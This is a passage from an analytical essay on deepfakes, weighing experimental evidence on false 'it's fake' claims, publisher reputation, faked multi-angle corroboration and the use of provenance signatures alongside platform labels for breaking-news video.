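The experiments offer less support for this view than they could have, because the researchers usually removed the source. Schiff and colleagues cropped news banners out of their videos, and Pawelczyk and colleagues blurred the account names. This let them isolate the effect of a denial or a label, but a "dividend" measured on an anonymous report may not apply to one from a broadcaster that viewers have trusted for years. Some indirect evidence suggests that reputations are harder to damage than belief in a single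 clip, since false deepfake claims generally didn't lower trust in the media in either team's experiments. In the German experiment, people who thought the real video was fake did trust the media less, but the correlation was weak (−0.20) and doesn't show which caused which.

Reputation and corroboration favour established publishers over newcomers, and people often trust sources because they agree with them. AI-generated video also makes corroboration easier to fake. For a few dollars, someone could generate the same flood from three angles and post the clips from three accounts. Three videos are strong evidence only if they come from people who could not have coordinated, so a platform would have to check the accounts' histories as well as the footage.

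For established publishers, the two approaches work best together. A broadcaster's reputation helps viewers only if they know the clip came from that broadcaster, which a signature can show. For a stranger's clip from a breaking event, a platform could show what it knows about the file and, separately, whether anyone has confirmed the event. For example, a viewer would see that a camera recorded a flood video, but that nobody has yet confirmed where or when.
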